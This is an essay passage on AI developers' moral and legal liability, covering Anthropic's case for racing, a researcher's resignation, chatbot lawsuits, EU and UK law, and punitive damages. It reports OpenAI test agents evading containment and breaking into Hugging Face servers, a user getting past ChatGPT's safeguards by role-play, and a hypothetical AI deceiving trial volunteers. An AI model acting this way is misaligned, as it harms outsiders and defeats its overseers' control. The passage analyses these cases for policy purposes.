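Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but does not estimate by how much. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's effect was small at first. According to Anthropic, the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, well before the company existed. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until it was less far ahead of what others had released. It also generally does not publish its research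 on making models more capable.

But according to the same document, several members of Anthropic's founding team worked out in 2019 how predictably AI improves with scale, and the team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. So when the founders argued that powerful AI was coming, they were describing a trend they had helped create. Anthropic's restraint may also have weakened. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. The company later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as pushing the frontier.

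Amodei's own case for slowing down suggests how much harm a company does by speeding up AI development. He believes that spending an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If so, a company that brought that moment forward by a year or two would have done great damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. On his view, then, Anthropic's early acceleration did fairly little harm, but any acceleration in 2026 does a lot. He adds that AI now increasingly helps to build its successors, which makes a leading company's advances matter more.

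The evidence for the benefit is also thin. In Amodei's main example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. That is plausible, but it comes from Anthropic's head and shows only that rivals became interested, not that risk fell.

A company can also enter the field without leading it, so one that leads has to justify leading as well as entering. Amodei notes that a careful company can influence its rivals without being in the lead, though less powerfully. If a company just behind the leaders cut the risk by 1.5 points through that influence and added only half a point itself, the chance of catastrophe in the example would be 11%, lower than if it led or stayed out.

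If a company lowers the risk by entering the AI race, it is not to blame for entering. If it mistakenly believed it would lower the risk, an honest and careful estimate would partly excuse it. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong financial interest in concluding that the world needs it, so outsiders have good reason to distrust its estimate.

### Those who left and those who stayed

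Employees face a similar choice. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Coxon, 27, researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked at the two companies for three years, but only about four months at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He left two months before he would have received his shares.

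He rejected the defense that someone else would build the system anyway. In a post reproduced in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." He thought a private company should not make such a decision alone, and that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

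Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a thread archived by The Code, that he stays because he hopes his safety research will make such outcomes less likely, and that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

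Coxon and Marks may both have chosen well. A pretraining researcher mostly makes models more capable, which speeds up the race, while a safety researcher works on the benefit that is supposed to outweigh that effect. The division is imperfect because safety work also makes models easier to sell.

Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon, but that doesn't make his departure pointless. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that replacement happens in a chain, in which each person who takes a job leaves another one open for somebody else to fill. Coxon's successor may well come from a rival, which would then lose a researcher.

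Coxon's resignation also had side effects of the kind Glover described. Glover thought that most people's refusals attract little notice, unlike those of someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Coxon was unknown, yet Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By paddo's count, Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February had reached about a million. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, describes growing alarm after Coxon left, but senators were already negotiating a bill, so it is hard to say how much he changed.

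Other employees have dissented without leaving. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI (Fortune, 2026). They were asking for help to slow all the companies down, which would not require any one of them to give up its place to a rival.

### What a company owes if the defense succeeds

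A company that justifies itself by claiming to be safer than its rivals should have to prove it, using measurements it does not control. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company with access like an employee's. But unless other developers submit to similar scrutiny, the evaluators' findings cannot be compared with rivals' records, and so do not show that Anthropic lowers the risk.

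The company should also use its lead to slow down. Under this defense, the lead is valuable because a careful company can use it to work on safety, and a company that always races to extend its lead never gets that benefit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also promises that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would mean more if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it, especially since the head of its alignment science team says there is no plan yet.

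Above all, the company should support rules that bind everyone, including rules that cost it money. If it races only because careless rivals would otherwise win, a law that restrains those rivals removes its reason to race. Competition makes it hard for one company to pause alone, but it doesn't excuse opposing a rule that would slow them all. Amodei has proposed such legislation. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and denies that any particular future for AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Lawmakers may take years, though, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Until lawmakers act, the other duties fall on the company alone.

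Even if this defense succeeds, it applies only to the decision to take part. It does not excuse later carelessness, such as OpenAI's failure to run its existing monitors on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the argument depends on the company being careful. The company also still has obligations to the people it hurts, just as Fletcher's pilot must pay for damage on the ground even after flying carefully.

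## When can an AI developer already be made to pay?

American law has no rule for AI like the one that made Fletcher's pilot pay for damage on the ground. People hurt by an AI system have to rely on tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on accidents and other wrongs. They usually sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or under product liability law, which covers defective products. State attorneys general can also sue companies that mislead consumers.

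None of the main cases has ended in a verdict. In one, a federal judge made an important early ruling before the parties settled, and the others still rest on allegations.

### Proving carelessness

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show that four things are more likely true than not:

1. The defendant had a duty to take reasonable care toward the plaintiff.
2. The defendant breached that duty by being careless.
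3. The carelessness caused the harm, in a way that was not too remote or unforeseeable.
4. The plaintiff suffered a kind of damage for which the law gives compensation.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies each element of negligence to AI. Duty is rarely an obstacle, because modern courts recognize a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. In California the duty covers strangers too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an AI bill that state law binds everyone, "without contract," not to injure other people or their property. But the law generally does not require anyone to stop a third party from doing harm unless they have a special relationship or have made the danger worse.

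To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a jury asks what a reasonable developer would have done. Ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, though Choi doubts that a court would demand cutting-edge methods that few people use. Following industry practice is not always enough. In a 1932 case, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none.

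Choi suggests that a standard used for doctors may suit AI better while methods are changing so quickly. Under that standard, professionals are careless only if they depart from an established practice in their field. This would work poorly for frontier models because a handful of companies set the customs of that field. If they all skipped the same precaution, none would be liable for skipping it.

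### Is a chatbot a product?

A maker can be liable for a design defect, meaning a design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, or for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Product liability is strict in theory, so a maker can be liable without having been careless, but Choi observes that courts now decide most of these cases by asking what was reasonable.

None of this applies unless the plaintiff shows that a product caused the harm. Choi notes that AI might not count as a product, because teams of people keep running and changing it after release, as they would a service. The leading ruling on this point came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company runs an app where people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of the app's chatbots and died by suicide.

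In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model. That part of the ruling could matter a great deal to developers whose models other companies build into their products.

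In her ruling, Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and other courts don't have to follow it. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Finding the defect

A plaintiff can argue that the design around an AI model was defective, even though nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produced a particular sentence. A jury doesn't need to understand the network's weights to decide that a chatbot for teenagers should end certain conversations, or that someone should read the alerts from a monitoring system.

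California also makes it easier for plaintiffs to prove that a design is defective. Since 1978, its courts have allowed a plaintiff to show that a product's design caused the injury, after which the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to propose a safer alternative design, which is harder with AI because a change that prevents one bad answer may cause others.

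In a Daily Journal report on a business owner's suit over ChatGPT's legal guidance, Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, said she expects a court to weigh the alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product. She sees the basic issue in such cases as whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisors. A chatbot that remembers a user's troubles and responds to them seems more like an advisor, since a library does neither.

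### When a user's act comes in between

In many of these cases, a person committed the final harmful act. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case summary, their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and that nobody acted even though its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

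OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, found information elsewhere, and got around the safeguards by claiming to be writing a character. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant was the only cause, and the law generally protects vulnerable people too. The argument that a user got around a safeguard is weak if teenagers can do so easily and the company knows that they do. But the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to Adam's death, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. The case is ongoing.

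The argument about terms of use fails when the victim was not a user and never agreed to them, as with Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's paranoid delusions about her.

A company may still be liable when someone else uses its system to commit a crime. American courts commonly hold a party liable for harm from another person's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the party's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that ignores a broken lock can be liable if a burglar attacks a guest. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. He thinks a developer has a better defense if someone else retrained the model and its behavior changed substantially.

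This legal test is stricter on developers than Hart and Honoré's view that a free and informed wrongdoer normally takes over responsibility. The plaintiff must still show that the model made a difference. If an attacker would have done the same thing with a search engine, the developer's carelessness did not cause the attack.

### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbot companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their systems' output as speech. Character Technologies told Judge Conway that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. The case settled, leaving the issue for another court.

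The defense is stronger against some claims than others. A rule that made a company liable whenever its chatbot expressed a dark idea would restrict what people can read. Requiring an age check would restrict much less, which is partly why plaintiffs' lawyers focus their complaints on design.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content, so a person defamed in a social media post generally can't sue the platform. Choi reports substantial doubt that the law covers AI output, because the system generates it itself. Courts have also increasingly allowed claims over the design of a platform even when Section 230 protects the posts on it. The argument that a model only rearranges what other people wrote is hard to believe when the model has composed a new message to a particular user.

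Neither defense would help much when an agent breaks into a computer, because a break-in is not speech or publishing.

### If Hugging Face had sued

If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in California, where OpenAI is based, it could have claimed negligence, which does not depend on a sale. Product liability would have fit the case badly, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

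*Duty* should be the easiest element to establish. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the state's general rule as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill." OpenAI started the agents and gave them their task, so it created the danger itself rather than merely failing to stop someone else from creating it.

Much of the evidence of breach is in OpenAI's own technical report. On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed several weaknesses and restarted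 its cyber tests on July 7, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI could reply that it acted on the July 5 discovery and then lost control through an unknown flaw. But after two alerts in nine days, a jury could easily conclude that a reasonable company would have kept the tests off for longer, or at least turned on the monitor it already had. OpenAI's best argument is that there is no settled standard for testing AI that can hack. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's surprising behavior as foreseeable, and as evidence of weak safeguards.

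*Causation.* If OpenAI had not restarted the tests, the break-in would not have happened when it did. Choi explains that the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable, which would weaken a defence that OpenAI did not foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Even that target was not a complete surprise, because in May agents in other OpenAI training runs had used Hugging Face access tokens they found exposed online. The report does not establish that the people running the July tests knew this.

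OpenAI could not defend itself by blaming the agents. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and the plaintiff still has to prove carelessness. Choi had also already called it unpersuasive to treat the model as an independent actor. The section therefore helps plaintiffs less than it first appears to.

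Hugging Face's own weak points could reduce its compensation, because California subtracts a plaintiff's share of the fault. For example, if a hypothetical loss was $10 million and the jury put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face, it would receive $8 million. Blaming JFrog for its faulty software would help OpenAI less, because a negligent defendant in California may have to pay all of the victim's economic loss apart from the victim's own share, even if someone else was also at fault.

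*Damage* may be the hardest element. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. The cleanup cost money, but negligence law mainly compensates for injuries to people and damage to property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property.

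Hugging Face has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agents entered and altered its own machines. Choi also describes data breaches as a notable exception to the rule against compensating purely financial loss. Still, a court might not compensate Hugging Face for the whole cleanup.

California's computer crime statute would solve that problem, because it lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking what an intruder changed. But it covers only people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee knew of the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face would therefore have a fairly strong case on fault under negligence law and on damage under the statute, but it could not be sure of proving both fault and damage under either law.

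Hugging Face may never find out whether a legal claim against OpenAI would succeed. In *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) took Delangue to be hinting that his company was too small to fight frontier developers in court. If so, a good legal claim was worth little to one of the better-known companies in AI, and would be worth even less to a small business.

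On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness," an attempt to meet the statute's knowledge requirement. LASST bases its right to sue on its claim that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident.

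In its lawsuit against OpenAI, LASST seeks a court order against further unauthorized access but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face will therefore receive no money from the suit even if LASST wins. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

### The states' cases against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states prepared with the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products.

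The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Other claims concern the collection of children's data without proper consent. The complaints also include the July break-in, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

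OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young users that many rival products lack. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the alleged incidents may predate that version, though the states doubt the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

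A state suing under consumer protection law can generally win by showing that a company misled the public. It usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' suit. But any penalties may go to the state and not to the people who were hurt. These cases also depend on what the company said about itself, so they would work less well against a developer that had promised little.

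The states suing OpenAI have reason to expect a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to end similar claims that nearly every state had brought over social media. But far fewer states have sued OpenAI so far.

| Case | Filed | Main claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Defective design of a chatbot app | Early ruling largely for Garcia, then a settlement |
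| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn and negligence | Allegations, no verdict |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams against OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2025 | ChatGPT reinforced a killer's delusions | Allegations, no verdict |
| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, and common-law claims | Allegations, no verdict |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | September 2026 | Unauthorized computer access by agents | Allegations, no verdict |
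| Eight states against OpenAI | October 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | Allegations, no verdict |

Dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI, and California's courts are handling many of their cases together. British Columbia sued in September. Florida has gone further than the other states by asking a judge to stop OpenAI from developing its technology for now. Nonprofit groups that sued five developers in November made a similar request.

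### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it comes inside a physical object. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

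The directive also deals with systems that nobody fully understands. A court can presume a defect, and leave the company to disprove it, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If a third party, such as a hacker, contributes to the damage, the company still owes the victim the same amount.

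In many member states, a producer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a frontier developer might well argue this. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the parents of a European teenager could use it but a company like Hugging Face could not. It covers harms such as injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

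The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with other claims. It would have made it easier for both individuals and businesses to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses harmed in the way Hugging Face was therefore have to rely on existing national laws on fault.

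The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that existing English law can deal with AI harms without a special regime. The statement carries weight but does not bind any court. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes, with negligence as the main fallback for people outside the contract, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis.

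English product liability is narrower than the EU's new version. The taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers a smart fridge with built-in AI but not a chatbot supplied on its own. So a British family in the Raines' position would probably have to prove negligence, while a family in France could sue over a defective product.

Relying on contracts suits businesses that can negotiate, but it offers little to people who have no contract with either company. A developer can use its contract to make the deployer responsible for testing and oversight. That decides which of the two companies bears the cost, but it does not by itself take away a third party's right to sue either one for negligence.

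### What no court has decided

No court has yet decided whether a developer must compensate a stranger for damage done by a system acting on its own. LASST's suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for such harm, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, but it does not ask for compensation. Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

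Foreseeability should become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other cases in which agents may have misbehaved, and LASST's complaint lists a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software repository.

Financial loss will remain hard to recover, especially for people further removed from the developer than Hugging Face was. The car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic or Cursor, and they didn't own the deleted database. If they lost bookings, their position would be much like that of the businesses near the gas leak. English courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. Making developers strictly liable would not help these businesses unless the law also changed which losses can be compensated.

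A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face found out only because OpenAI came forward. If a developer kept quiet, or never noticed what its agents had done, the victim might have nobody to name in a complaint.

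## Could lawsuits deter the worst harms?

Lawsuits can deter harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. A company that cares only about money takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. Such a company would buy a $1 million monitoring system to prevent $3 million in damages, but if the system would prevent only $500,000 in damages, the company would pay the victims instead.

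Economists are content with both results, as long as the damages equal the harm. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of someone deciding whether to drive to work. The driver already considers the fuel and time the trip will take, because they are his own. He bears much less of the harm from hitting a pedestrian unless the law makes him pay for it. Weil wants AI companies to be as cautious as if they owned the world and stood to lose all of its value.

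### Lawsuits or rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that help determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

Liability has an advantage over regulation if companies understand their own activity better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Weil thinks this is true of AI, since most of the expertise is inside the leading developers. Even they don't know how to make their systems reliably safe, so he doubts that a regulator could write a rule that would. A developer facing liability could still decide to wait six months for better safety methods.

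*Can the company pay for the harm?* If it can't, it has too little reason to prevent it.

Victims might not sue, either because they don't know which system caused the damage or because they don't want a long legal fight with a rich company. Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had broken in and still did not sue. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

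Lawsuits are less expensive to run than regulation, because courts have to act only when someone brings a case, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. The savings matter a great deal when there are millions of drivers to supervise, but much less for a handful of frontier AI developers, since supervising them would cost very little compared with a catastrophe.

For a deleted database, these factors mostly favor liability. If a disaster killed a million people, the company could not pay for the harm, and the courts might not be working. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack information and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Society generally does better, he concluded, by using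 both.

### A disaster too big to pay for

A hypothetical developer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. A precaution that costs $400 million a year would halve that chance. The developer can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt.

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% chance | $1 billion | $200 million |
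| Expected yearly loss at a 0.5% chance | $500 million | $100 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $500 million | $100 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $400 million | $400 million |
| Result | Worth taking, by $100 million | Not worth taking, by $300 million |

The developer declines the precaution even if it is certain to lose in court. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer had at least $80 billion to lose.

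Some developers do have that much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which would cover the disaster in the example, at least on paper. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so much of the money may be gone by the time a court awards damages.

Larger disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, about 76 times what Anthropic has. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, but the total would still be far more than Anthropic could pay. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more if the death toll doubles.

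The example covers only money. The people who run AI companies also would not want to kill a million people, and they could die in a large enough catastrophe themselves. Deterrence is needed only if conscience and fear don't make them careful enough.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make companies pay for the disasters they risk. Companies would owe these damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

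In the example, the developer could not pay $80 billion of the $100 billion loss. A 1% yearly chance of that unpaid loss is an expected loss of $800 million a year. If the system also causes four smaller harms a year, courts could add $200 million in punitive damages to the award for each one.

The developer now has a financial reason to take the precaution. If it halves the number of smaller harms as well as the chance of disaster, the developer pays punitive damages twice a year instead of four times. That saves $400 million, in addition to the original $100 million. The total of $500 million equals society's saving and exceeds the precaution's cost. The example leaves out what the developer would also save on ordinary compensation for the smaller harms.

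In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The volunteers can sue, and the harm shows that the system would deceive and coerce people to reach its goal. A more patient system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it could do something far worse.

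The July break-in seems like another candidate, because OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders but did limited damage. Under Weil's scheme, a jury would consider how much worse the break-in could have been, based on what OpenAI knew or should have known when it started the test. The chance of a large award might also have persuaded Hugging Face to sue.

The jury's task would be extremely hard. In one of Weil's examples, the probability that a system kills a million people is 0.01%, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the second has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in ten million instead, the expected cost of that risk would fall to $8 billion. Nobody can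 measure the chance of extinction well enough to tell one in a million from one in ten million.

Weil expects experts for each side to give competing estimates. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate in every case, as long as they are not biased on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. That is right when errors cancel out over many cases, but it is less reassuring if there are only a few cases and one could bankrupt a company.

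Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They currently require malice or recklessness, not just ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court has also indicated that the Constitution rarely allows them to reach ten times the compensation. An award of $200 million on top of $5 million in compensation would be 40 times the compensation.

Weil does not expect judges to change this on their own. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes paying, but courts did not adopt the idea. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning.

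### Do small harms track large ones?

The example assumed that the same precaution halves both the smaller harms and the chance of disaster. A developer might instead find a cheap way to stop the smaller harms without reducing the chance of disaster. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes putting more of the punitive damages on harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

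How much this helps depends on what courts can find out. The next table compares three precautions in the same example. In one column, courts always add $200 million to each smaller harm. In the other, they know the true chance of disaster and adjust the amount.

| The precaution halves | Saving to society from fewer disasters | Developer's saving if courts always add $200 million | Developer's saving if courts adjust |
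|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of harm | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Only the chance of disaster | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Only the smaller harms | $0 | $400 million | $0 |

With a fixed charge, the developer would spend up to $400 million a year on a precaution that does nothing to prevent the disaster, but would refuse to spend the same amount on one that halves the chance of disaster but doesn't reduce the smaller harms. Courts could fix both problems by adjusting the charge, but they would need to know the chance of disaster, which experts disagree about. If the developer eliminated the smaller harms, courts would have no cases in which to charge it.

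Some recent incidents support the assumption, but others don't. Better containment and monitoring would probably have prevented the July break-in, and they would also help against an agent attempting something much worse. Teaching a chatbot to handle conversations about suicide better could save many lives, but it would do little to stop someone from using a model to make a pathogen. Punitive damages for catastrophic risk therefore make sense for the break-in but very little sense for the chatbot.

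Punitive damages also work only if there are enough near misses. In the example there are 400 smaller harms for every disaster, so the developer would pay a manageable $200 million for each. If there were only two, it would have to pay $40 billion for each, which it could not afford either. Weil similarly notes that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times as large as the most a company can insure, but with ten they can cover a harm only up to ten times as large.

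Lawsuits probably can't deter companies from risking human extinction. Eight billion lives, valued at $10 million each, come to $80,000 trillion. Even if a company could insure itself for $1 trillion, the threshold Weil used in his original paper, courts could charge it the full amount only if there were 80,000 near misses for every extinction.

AI systems often cause small harms now, but that could change as they improve. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would make failed attempts first, or would care only about a short-term goal and not mind getting caught. He admits that nobody knows how common such warnings will be. If they prove rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

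### Paying without having been careless

Weil would also make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If a tiger bites a neighbor, its owner has to pay even if they took care to cage it securely.

His main reason is that courts deciding negligence claims usually consider how carefully someone acted and ignore whether they should have acted at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or required such a heavy car. For a frontier developer, the most important decision may be whether to train or release a model at all. A developer that took every established precaution could escape a negligence claim even if it should have waited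 a year. Under strict liability, it would have to weigh the risk that remained after those precautions.

Weil thinks courts could treat training and releasing some advanced models as abnormally dangerous without departing far from existing law. But he thinks they probably won't, because judges have so far not accepted that developing software can be that dangerous.

Strict liability makes careful companies pay for accidents that were not their fault, so one objection is that it punishes them. But careful companies should have fewer accidents, and so pay less. If a careful developer causes one accident for every ten that a careless rival causes, it pays a tenth as much. It can also be held liable without being blamed, much like Fletcher's careful pilot.

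The objection is stronger against punitive damages. Many people think these should express society's disapproval, which is one reason courts require malice or recklessness. A developer that had taken every known precaution would understandably resent paying $200 million as a punishment. Weil's proposal is closer to a charge for imposing risk, and it would be easier to defend if it were called that.

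*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that founders who face crippling fines or jail for downstream harms will build fewer general-purpose tools. The firm would rather regulate harmful uses than development. It backs AI startups, so it has a financial interest in this position, and making a company pay damages doesn't require sending anyone to jail. Weil replies that if a model's benefits are much larger than its risks, the developer and its customers will still want to go ahead, and higher prices can cover the liability. Liability would slow development mainly when the expected harm approached the benefits, and society should want it to slow down then.

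Weil's reply works only if the developer receives most of the benefit. A medical model might bring the public $3 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in expected harm, leaving society $1 billion better off. But if the developer earns only $1 billion from the model and has to pay for all of the harm, it loses $1 billion and shelves the model. Strict liability can therefore stop some useful work. A government could make up the difference by subsidizing the most valuable uses, which seems better than leaving victims uncompensated.

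### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

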